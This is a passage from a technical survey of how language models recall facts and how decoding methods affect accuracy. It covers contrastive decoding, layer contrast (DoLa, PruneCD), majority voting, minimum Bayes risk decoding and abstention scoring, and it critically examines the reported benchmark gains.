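Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism in models whose reasoning users can switch on or off. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Compared with no reasoning, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions like those in *Inside-Out*. Writing the sentence once helped less. Evidently the computation the network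 does for each extra token helps recall even when the tokens carry no information. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank.

Real reasoning helped more than filler, so its content matters too. It often listed facts related to the question and rarely contained a chain of deductions. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit, measured by how often at least one of several samples was correct. A related fact in the context seems to make the stored answer more probable, much as the opening of a Wikipedia article does in the storage tests.

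The same process can spread errors. Gekhman and colleagues checked the recalled facts with web search and found that reasoning containing an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a false answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, but that rewarding correct answers during training can teach them to do it better.

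### Confident errors about facts the model can state

A small change to the prompt can also make a model wrongly answer a question that it otherwise answers reliably. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at temperature 0.5. They then asked the same questions with a different introduction, such as an instruction to be accurate, a persona or an ordinary request for help. Under greedy decoding, the models answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions incorrectly.

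Llama 3.1 8B first named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland. When instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox. The instruction may not be the only cause of the change, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three.

The experiment included only questions that were answered correctly at first, so it could detect only losses. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rephrasing their questions, but they compared overall results for two phrasings, so gains on some facts could have cancelled out losses on others.

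Simhi and colleagues tested whether the network still contained the information by steering its internal activations. They calculated the average difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered. On one set of questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts the model had shown it could state, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had failed all six times. These results support their division of the errors into two kinds, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

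The models made some of the errors with high confidence. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. They set the threshold for high confidence where it best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, measure and question set, an average of 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts counted as high-confidence. These errors also recurred across different introductions more often than chance would explain.

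An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found confident errors of this kind in Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Instruction training made confidence less informative. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Filters that reject uncertain answers missed many of the confident errors.

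Lowering the temperature cannot correct errors that already occur under greedy decoding. For example, a model might give 1961 a probability of 0.40 as a painter's birth year and the true year, 1962, a probability of 0.25. No temperature makes 1962 more probable than 1961. A new prompt can, because it changes the model's original probabilities. Reasoning also changes them, by adding text to the context. If the model first recalls that the painter graduated in 1984 at the age of 22, the probability of 1962 might rise to 0.60 and that of 1961 fall to 0.20. Greedy decoding would then give the right answer.

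Before the model has written any reasoning, the probability of an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Decoding picks one of these texts, so the temperature can still affect the answer by changing which facts appear in the reasoning. If the reasoning gives the graduation year as 1983, the most probable year of birth may be 1961 again. To find out whether a model lacks a fact, a tester should therefore ask for it in several contexts, with and without reasoning, and check any intermediate facts as well as the final answer.

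## Decoding by contrasting layers or a strong model with a weaker one

Contrastive decoding can change which answer ranks first without a new prompt or a chain of reasoning. It compares two sets of predictions for the same context, one better and one worse, and favours the tokens whose probability rises most from the worse set to the better one. The worse predictions can come from a smaller model, from an earlier layer of the same network, or from the same network with some layers removed. Researchers have reported large gains in truthfulness from these methods, but mostly on one test where a model can also score higher by refusing less often.

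### How the contrast works

In the simplest version, the score of a token $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_S(x) - \log p_W(x)$$

where $p_S$ is its probability under the better predictions and $p_W$ its probability under the worse ones. The decoder considers only plausible tokens, which it selects with the min-p rule: $p_S(x)$ must be at least a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the highest probability in $p_S$.

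Suppose a strong and a weak model give these probabilities to three possible next tokens, and no other token is plausible:

| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| False | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 |

Greedy decoding from the strong model picks the false token. The contrast picks the true one, because its probability is six times as high in the strong model as in the weak one, while the false token's is barely higher. Without the plausibility rule, the nonsense token would score highest, because its probability is a hundred times as high in the strong model (0.01) as in the weak one (0.0001). The rule excludes it because 0.01 is below the cut-off of 0.04. Changing the strong model's temperature could not have made the true token the most probable.

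The plausibility rule also limits what the contrast can correct. If the strong model gives one token more than 91% of the probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the decoder has only one choice. This keeps the contrast from changing easy tokens, such as the second half of a word, but also from correcting confident mistakes. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on the leading answer, so the method can probably change fewer tokens in post-trained models.

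Many versions keep part of the strong model's own preference. In the general formula given in *Beyond Tokens*, the decoder adds a multiple of the difference to the strong model's logits, which amounts to

$$P(x) \propto p_S(x)\left(\frac{p_S(x)}{p_W(x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

A $\beta$ of zero gives the strong model's own distribution. In the example, the true token becomes more probable than the false one once $\beta$ exceeds 0.17, and at 0.5 the true token has 63% of the probability.

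### A large model against a small one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding* to make text more fluent and coherent. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's should remove some of these faults from the large model's text. They paired OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, with a 125-million-parameter model from the same family. In one example, the large model put much of its probability on repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and only 0.1 on the correct continuation, "1961". After the subtraction, "1961" scored much higher than the repetitions.

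Human raters judged the contrastive text more coherent than nucleus samples 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent, but the experiments did not measure whether its claims were true.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the method on reasoning and recall. They used LLaMA-65B, a base model, as the strong model and compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding. The table shows how the choice of weak model affected accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with $\beta = 0.5$.

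| Weak model | Accuracy of LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 51.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% |
| 7 billion, about 10% of the way through training | 57.0% |
| 7 billion, fully trained | 49.9% |

The fully trained 7-billion-parameter model was too capable to work well as the weaker model, because subtracting its predictions also removed skills that the two models shared. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, increasing the contrast strength $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 44.6%.

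The gains depended on written reasoning, and the contrast brought no consistent improvement without it. In a hand check of 100 problems, the contrast reduced missing steps and misunderstandings but raised the number of arithmetic errors from 4 to 8.

The same settings slightly lowered accuracy on factual recall, from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. O'Brien and Lewis checked samples of the TriviaQA answers marked wrong and found that about half were right. Correcting for this raised both TriviaQA scores by about 14 points, but greedy decoding still scored 2 points higher.

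### The contrast as a forecast of a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, some of whom also developed REAL sampling, offer an explanation of why the method works. If a token's logit rises between a small model and a large one, it would probably rise further in an even larger one. They proved that if every logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, the contrast gives exactly the logits of a larger, hypothetical model, up to a constant factor. For the formula with $\beta$, the size of that model is

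$$s_H = s_S\left(\frac{s_S}{s_W}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $s_S$ and $s_W$ are the sizes of the strong and weak models. With 65 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and $\beta = 0.5$, the contrast imitates a model with about 430 billion. At $\beta = 1$ the figure is 2.8 trillion, and the drop in O'Brien and Lewis's results at that setting suggests that the forecast had gone too far.

The theorem also helps explain why the two models should come from the same family. If they were trained on different texts, the contrast treats a difference in their data as a trend and exaggerates it.

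Real logits do not change linearly with model size, so contrasting two models can rank a common answer too low. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a question's clues point to bees. Even a tiny model gives "Bees" a high probability, which leaves the larger model little room to raise it. The tiny model gives "Invertebrates" almost no probability and the larger model gives it somewhat more, so the contrast ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates do not fit the clues. The researchers call this error "obvious blindness".

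Their alternative, asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. They ran models of several sizes on Wikipedia text and estimated the probability that each likely token would approach in an infinitely large model. They then retrained the small model so that subtracting its logits from the large model's would produce those estimates. Decoding this way takes no more computation than ordinary contrastive decoding.

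They tested it on the prompts that Lee and colleagues had used for factual-nucleus sampling. Error is again the share of names in the generated text that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, and diversity is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. All methods sampled from at most 20 tokens.

| Model and method | Nucleus threshold | Error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, ordinary probabilities | 0.8 | 43.3% | 29.7% |
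| Pythia 6.9B, contrastive decoding | 0.6 | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, asymptotic probability decoding | 0.6 | 40.0% | 38.8% |
| OPT 6.7B, ordinary probabilities | 1 | 34.3% | 31.3% |
| OPT 6.7B, contrastive decoding | 0.6 | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| OPT 6.7B, asymptotic probability decoding | 0.6 | 32.3% | 37.0% |

For both models, the new method had less error and more diversity than ordinary sampling, but it produced about twice as many severely repetitive texts as contrastive decoding at the same threshold (5.2% compared with 2.5% for OPT). Most of the error remained in every row.

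The method also raised Pythia's accuracy on common-sense questions from 65.8% to 68.5%, while a Pythia model almost twice as large scored 66.0%. However, the researchers kept only questions whose correct answer was already among the model's 20 most probable tokens. The result therefore measures how well the method reorders likely candidates, and is little evidence of how it performs when the correct answer is ranked lower.

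### Contrasting the layers of one model

A second model is unnecessary if the weaker predictions come from inside the first. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, built on the observation that a network's predictions change from layer to layer. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may give Seattle a similar probability throughout, while the probability of the correct answer, Olympia, rises in the higher layers. DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, chooses each token in four steps:

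1. Take the network's internal state at several earlier layers, and pass each one directly to the part of the network that normally turns the final state into token probabilities. This gives an early prediction for each layer.
2. Measure how much each early prediction differs from the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions.
3. Select the layer with the largest divergence.
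4. Score every plausible token by the logarithm of its final probability minus the logarithm of its probability at the selected layer.

The selection is meant to find a layer just before the network adds factual information. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers.

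Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA base models. The table includes FACTOR, a benchmark in which a model chooses the correct continuation of a long passage from four options. Each cell gives the score with ordinary decoding, then with DoLa.

| LLaMA model | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | TruthfulQA, best answer ranked first | TruthfulQA, free text both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
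| 7 billion | 58.3%, 62.0% | 58.6%, 62.2% | 25.6%, 32.2% | 26.9%, 40.8% |
| 13 billion | 61.1%, 62.5% | 62.6%, 66.2% | 28.3%, 28.9% | 32.4%, 44.6% |
| 33 billion | 63.8%, 65.4% | 69.5%, 70.3% | 31.7%, 30.5% | 31.7%, 49.1% |
| 65 billion | 63.6%, 66.2% | 72.2%, 72.4% | 30.8%, 31.1% | 34.8%, 49.2% |

DoLa increased decoding time by only 1% to 8%. It also corrected some common misconceptions. For example, the 33-billion-parameter model dated the official signing of the Declaration of Independence to 4 July 1776 without DoLa, and to 2 August with it.

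The best layers for DoLa depended on the task. Chuang and colleagues divided each network into two to four groups of layers and used test or validation questions to choose a group. The highest group worked best on TruthfulQA, and the lowest on FACTOR and on reasoning. They suggest that the low layers suit long answers, which contain many words that need no factual knowledge. This can't guide the choice when the kind of answer isn't known in advance. Choosing layers at random gave worse results than not using DoLa.

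### Tracking each token through the layers

DoLa compares the final prediction with one layer, the same for every candidate token. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, instead follow each candidate across a group of layers. They divide the token's probability at each layer by its total over the group, which gives shares $r_l(x)$ that add up to 1, and calculate how evenly those shares are spread:

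$$E(x) = -\sum_l r_l(x)\ln r_l(x) \qquad P(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-\lambda E(x)}$$

A token whose probability rises suddenly across the layers has a low entropy $E$, so it loses less probability than one that was likely at every layer. Suppose a true token has probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 at four layers, and a false one has 0.40 at all four. Their entropies are 0.76 and 1.39. With $\lambda = 1$, the adjusted weights are 0.14 for the true token and 0.10 for the false one, so the true token now ranks higher.

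Wu and colleagues treat a sudden rise as a sign of factual knowledge, but their own example suggests something weaker. For a question about the Chinese Revolution whose answer was Sun Yat-sen, the candidates that rose sharply included "Sun" but also "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen", so the pattern distinguished names from other words but didn't single out the right name.

The method still improved recall somewhat. For Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy rose from 44.4% under greedy decoding to 46.9% on TriviaQA, and from 21.8% to 24.0% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. On FACTOR, the method gained at most 1.7 points. DoLa did worse than greedy decoding on all three parts of FACTOR in this experiment, scoring 47.9% on the part written by experts, compared with 64.8% for greedy decoding.

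### Removing layers instead of stopping early

In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that early layers make a poor contrast because their predictions contain almost no information. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the final predictions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 1.37. DoLa's early-layer predictions had an entropy of 11.75, almost the same as the 11.76 of a uniform distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens. On average, the 25 most probable tokens at the early layer included fewer than one of the final 25.

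Subtracting a uniform distribution changes every token's score by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Li and colleagues had already noted that their method reduces to maximising the strong model's probability in this case. If the early layers' predictions are nearly uniform, DoLa should therefore behave much like greedy decoding.

Yu and colleagues also found that DoLa's choice of layer hardly varied. It consistently chose the lowest layer available when limited to the upper half of the network, and layer 0 when limited to the lower half. The earliest available layer's predictions diverged most from the final layer's, whether or not the next token stated a fact.

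PruneCD gets its weaker predictions by skipping a few of the model's middle layers. To choose them, the researchers removed one layer at a time and measured how much the model's accuracy fell on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. They skipped the layers whose removal reduced accuracy the most, such as layers 6, 7, 9 and 12. The resulting predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared an average of 15.5 of the top 25 tokens with the full model. Running both versions side by side slowed generation by only 6%.

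With the same Llama model, PruneCD raised the share of TruthfulQA answers rated both true and informative from 37.3% to 79.0%, and TriviaQA accuracy from 67.0% to 67.5%. The next table compares these gains with those of the other layer-based methods, in percentage points over greedy decoding.

| Method and model | TruthfulQA, free text | TruthfulQA, best answer ranked first | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
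| DoLa, Llama-2-7B-chat (Wu and colleagues) | +9.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Cross-layer entropy, Llama-2-7B-chat (Wu and colleagues) | +21.8 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| DoLa, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Yu and colleagues) | +15.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| PruneCD, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Yu and colleagues) | +41.7 | +4.2 | +0.5 |

If these methods made models much better at stating facts, accuracy should rise on TriviaQA too. The gap between the columns needs another explanation.

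### Refusals that count as true

TruthfulQA's free-text test rates "I have no comment" as truthful but not informative. Yu and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to give this reply unless it was completely certain. A decoder can therefore raise the combined score by making the model ignore that instruction, even if the model then makes more false claims.

DoLa did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the share of untruthful answers from 11% to 21% and the share rated informative from 42% to 66%. The combined score rose by 15 points. PruneCD reduced untruthful answers to 7%, but many of its informative answers consisted of "I have no comment" followed by a short explanation of why the model was unsure. The automatic judges rated these as both truthful and informative. They may be more useful than a bare refusal, but they do not answer the question.

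Chuang and colleagues report refusals separately, so it is possible to exclude them. The last column below is calculated from their figures without the refusals, assuming that the judge rated every refusal truthful.

| Model and method | Rated truthful | Refused | False answers | True share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, ordinary decoding | 62.5% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39% |
| LLaMA-33B, contrast with LLaMA-7B | 81.5% | 62.7% | 18.5% | 50% |
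| LLaMA-33B, DoLa | 56.4% | 8.2% | 43.6% | 53% |
| LLaMA-65B, ordinary decoding | 50.2% | 19.1% | 49.8% | 38% |
| LLaMA-65B, contrast with LLaMA-7B | 75.0% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 55% |
| LLaMA-65B, DoLa | 54.3% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 52% |

Contrasting the model with a smaller one roughly halved the number of false answers, largely by making the model refuse more. DoLa made the 33-billion-parameter model state more falsehoods in total, but a larger share of the answers it gave were true, an improvement that refusals alone do not explain. When asked about the effects of red shoes, though, the model declined to comment under ordinary decoding, while with DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide.

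The repetition penalty used in both DoLa and PruneCD, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared, might also reduce refusals. If the penalty covers the prompt as well as the answer, it discourages "I have no comment", since the prompt contains those words. Comparing each method with greedy decoding under the same penalty would show how much of the gain comes from the contrast.

The judge also introduces errors. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the question is what happens to a carp that swims up a waterfall on the Yellow River. Greedy decoding produced a refusal to answer, while their method produced the answer that falling water pressure would probably kill the carp. They present this answer as truthful, but the explanation is doubtful.

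### Scores that rise without a better answer

Multiple-choice tests avoid refusals, but some of their scores depend on the answers' probabilities as well as their order. One TruthfulQA measure, MC2, is the share of probability that the true options receive together. DoLa raised MC2 by 13 to 23 points in the four LLaMA models, but in the three larger ones it hardly increased how often the best answer ranked first.

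MC2 can rise while a false answer remains the most probable. Suppose a false option has a probability of 0.60 and two true ones have 0.25 and 0.15, giving an MC2 of 40%. A temperature of 2 would raise MC2 to 53% without changing the order of the options. Contrastive scores are on a different scale from ordinary probabilities, so part of DoLa's gain on this measure could come from rescaling.

Results also differ between tests in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the network's attention patterns to choose the layer to contrast. On TruthfulQA, Gemma-7B, a Google model, ranked the best answer first on 31.5% of questions without contrastive decoding and on about 37% with DoLa or any of the new variants. On FACTOR, contrastive methods sometimes lowered the accuracy of the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

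Researchers also tune these methods separately for each test. Yu and colleagues used a contrast strength of 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA but only 0.1 to 0.3 on other factual questions, where a strong contrast presumably did harm. They also tried PruneCD with a single strength of 0.2 for every task and layers chosen only on TruthfulQA. With those settings, its gain for the 8-billion-parameter model shrank to 0.3 points on Natural Questions and 0.2 on StrategyQA, which requires multi-step inference, but stayed at 4.3 points on GSM8K. Contrasts again seem to help more with reasoning than with recall.

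### The right baseline

A contrastive decoder usually combines the contrast with the plausibility rule. The rule alone can produce a gain over plain sampling, because it removes improbable tokens and brings the output closer to greedy decoding.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, studied the two changes separately in models that describe images. In this setting, the weaker predictions come from the same model given a damaged input, such as an image with added noise. The table shows the share of captions for 500 images that mention an object absent from the image.

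| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the rule and a noisy-image contrast | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Adding the contrast to the plausibility rule made the captions worse in all three models, and greedy decoding produced the best captions. For LLaVA, replacing the contrast with random noise of similar size reduced the error from 57.2% to 51.4%. The contrast raised the scores of 67% of the objects the model named that were not in the image, and of 61% of those that were.

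*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about yes/no questions on whether an object is in an image. Under greedy decoding, the contrast shifted answers towards "yes", which helped only if the model had been answering "no" too often. Bendre and colleagues added the same constant to every question's "yes" score, a correction that needs no information about the image. This gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested.

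These findings do not carry over directly to text, where the weaker predictions come from smaller models or other layers. From the start, O'Brien and Lewis compared their results with greedy decoding. They also tested the plausibility rule without the contrast and found that it did not explain the gains from taking a majority vote over many sampled solutions. The objection therefore does not undermine their result on mathematics.

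### Tests on post-trained models

Most of the early results came from base models. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested contrastive methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, greedy decoding gave answers that were both truthful and informative 61% of the time, and all seven versions of DoLa scored lower, at 58% to 60%. A difference of two to six questions does not prove that DoLa does harm, but the results are far from the gains of 12 to 17 points that Chuang and colleagues reported for base models. Sun used a reimplementation of DoLa because the original code did not work with Llama 3.

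A difference in refusal rates may explain why Yu and colleagues found a 15-point gain with a similar model. Only 42% of their greedy answers were informative, which left many refusals to convert into answers. In Sun's test, about 69% of greedy answers were informative, and in one run of 200 questions, only 7.5% of them contained "I have no comment".

Contrasting models mainly made the answers more cautious. On 100 questions, the share rated truthful rose from 66% to 93%, but the share rated informative fell from 69% to 61%, and the share rated both fell from 59% to 57%. As Sun increased the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, the combined score fell from 66% to 40%, though Sun tested each setting on only 50 or 100 questions.

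Lowering the temperature to 0.3 did as well as any of the contrastive methods. It raised the score by 1 point on the full set of 817 questions, a gain that chance could explain. Asking the model to reason before answering raised the score by 12 points on 200 questions.

The choice of judge affected the scores more than most decoding methods did. Sun had three language models judge the same 817 greedy answers. Llama-3.3-70B rated 61% of them both truthful and informative, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 51%, and GPT-6 Astra 39%. When the Llama model revised its own answers, its score rose by 3.1 points with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and fell by 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra. Most of the disagreement was over revisions longer than the original answers. Sun recommends using judges from several model families, matching the length allowed for each answer, and reporting truthfulness and informativeness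 separately.

Contrastive methods need a model's full token probabilities or its internal layers, so outside researchers can test them only on models with downloadable weights. The models in these experiments are much less capable than the leading commercial ones.

### Whether the original sampler was at fault

A contrast can correct a false answer even when the error was in the model's distribution and not introduced by ordinary decoding. In the example with three tokens, the strong model gave the false token a probability of 0.40 and the true one 0.30.

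Both methods use additional information to compute a new distribution. When two models are contrasted, some of that information comes from outside the strong model, and Chang and colleagues describe the result as a forecast of what a better model would predict. Contrasting layers uses information from only one network. If it corrects a wrong answer, that suggests the network contained some evidence for the true answer, as studies of hidden knowledge also indicate, but that this evidence was not reflected in the probabilities the sampler received.

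The formula has no term for truth, so it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the labels "true" and "false" in the example were swapped, greedy decoding would be correct and the contrast would introduce the error. The method helps only when true tokens gain more than false ones from the weaker predictions to the stronger ones. The lower TriviaQA scores in O'Brien and Lewis's experiment show that this condition can fail.

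It also fails when both sets of predictions share the error. Suppose a strong model gives a popular myth a probability of 0.55 and the truth 0.35, while a weak model gives them 0.40 and 0.30. The myth has gained more, so the contrast favours it. Lin and colleagues found that larger base models were often less truthful on TruthfulQA, which implies that some myths do gain probability with model size. A forecast of a still larger model's predictions would then extend the trend. Chuang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods cannot correct misinformation that a model learned in training.

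Contrasting two sets of predictions can also cancel out knowledge they share. Bendre and colleagues found that LLaVA's internal activations showed whether an object was in the image almost as clearly with a misleading instruction in the prompt as without one. Subtracting one set of predictions from the other therefore removed most of the information that could have exposed a false "yes".

If neither model has seen a person's birthday, each may give all 365 dates the same probability. Every date then has a score of zero. In practice the two sets of probabilities would differ slightly by chance, and those differences would determine which date the method chooses.

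## Choosing the best-supported claim or declining to answer

Contrastive decoding computes new probabilities. A decoder can instead keep the model's own probabilities and use them as evidence to decide which claim to assert, if any. The best decision depends on how much support each claim has and how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

### Voting over repeated answers

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a system samples many answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and returns the most common one, which need not make up more than half of the samples.

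Suppose a true claim has a probability of 0.40 and four false ones have 0.15 each. A single draw is right 40% of the time. The table shows how often a vote is right, with ties broken at random. In the last column, the true claim has a probability of 0.15 and one of the false claims has 0.40.

| Draws | True claim leads (0.40) | False claim leads (true claim 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% |
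| 5 | 55% | 11% |
| 20 | 84% | 4% |
| 40 | 96% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.02% |

Voting therefore removes most decoding errors but makes distribution errors nearly permanent. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most probable answer. On the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, wrong answers outvoted correct ones more than a quarter of the time for both models they tested, GPT-4.1-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

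A vote adds up all the wordings and chains of reasoning that lead to the same claim, so it can find the best-supported claim when greedy decoding misses it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites an early result in which a vote over 40 chains of reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Bay and Yearick (2026) measured the limit of such gains in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely changed, although the correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where most answers were wrong but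 the wrong answers varied.

Voting over sampled answers can raise average accuracy while making correct answers less likely on many individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting tends to select it, whereas a single sample would occasionally be correct. More samples improve accuracy only when the correct answer is the most common one, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that they always do. On a mixture of easy and hard questions, accuracy can rise and then fall as samples are added, according to research cited in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time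 Intelligence* (2026).

A better way of choosing among the samples could correct only some of these errors. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models gave 16 responses to each of 150 questions, and the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses 43% of the time.

### The cost in samples

The number of samples a vote needs depends on how far the leading answer is ahead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over $K$ independent draws returns the leading answer with a probability of at least

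$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma$ is the leader's margin over the runner-up. With five answers and a margin of 0.25, the formula guarantees 95% reliability from 141 draws. This is cautious, since 40 draws are enough in the example above. With a margin of 0.05, the guarantee takes 3,506 draws. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that growth with the inverse square of the margin is unavoidable in the worst case.

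A vote among a small number of voters can improve accuracy only slightly when many answers are plausible. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), 20 voters diagnosed 1,500 clinical cases, choosing from more than 100 possible diseases, and the vote was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

Systems can use fewer samples overall if they draw more answers to questions they predict will be difficult, or if they give confident answers more weight. Li and Long calculated the ideal allocation, which gives most of the samples to questions where the correct answer has a narrow lead. But a system cannot follow it exactly without knowing which answers are correct, and agreement among samples does not show this. Measuring a vote's accuracy therefore requires questions with known answers. Li and Long used 659 such questions from GSM8K to choose the number of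 votes, and with the same questions could guarantee with 95% confidence that GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was below 10.9%. The error rate on other GSM8K questions was 3.9%.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A vote is of little use when every sample is different, because each answer gets only one vote. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 translations of each sentence in their test sets, and all 1,000 were different for 42% to 87% of the sentences, depending on the language pair.

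Minimum Bayes risk decoding gives partial credit for similarity. It picks the candidate $h$ that agrees best, on average, with the $S$ sampled answers:

$$y^* = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h)$$

The function $u$ measures how good $h$ would be if the sample $y^{(s)}$ were the right answer. If $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. If $u$ instead gives partial credit for similarity, an empty translation scores badly even if it is the most probable text, because it resembles none of the other samples. The candidates are usually the samples themselves, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples, which means 900 comparisons per sentence.

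The choice of $u$ can change which claim the system makes. Suppose a model dates a bridge to 1920 with probability 0.40, and to 1950 and 1951 with probability 0.30 each. A vote returns 1920. If $u$ penalises each year of error equally, the method returns 1950, which has an expected error of 12.3 years, compared with 18.3 for 1920. The 1950 answer is better for someone who needs a rough date, but not for someone who needs the exact year.

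If $u$ penalises the squared error, the best answer is the average, 1938, even though the model gave that year no probability. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) treats it as an advantage that the method can compute answers that no sample contains. This can be an advantage where a compromise makes sense, but for a date it can produce a claim with no support.

For ordinary text, $u$ typically measures how similar two sentences are, according to *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025). Such a measure can give a high score to sentences that contradict each other, such as "The painter was born in 1961" and "The painter was born in 1962", because they differ only in the year.

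### When an answer is worth giving

Voting and minimum Bayes risk decoding always return an answer. If a person's birthday never appeared in the model's training data, even the best-supported date is almost certainly wrong, and the system should abstain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule that specifies when to do so. The test instructions name a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score is

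$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

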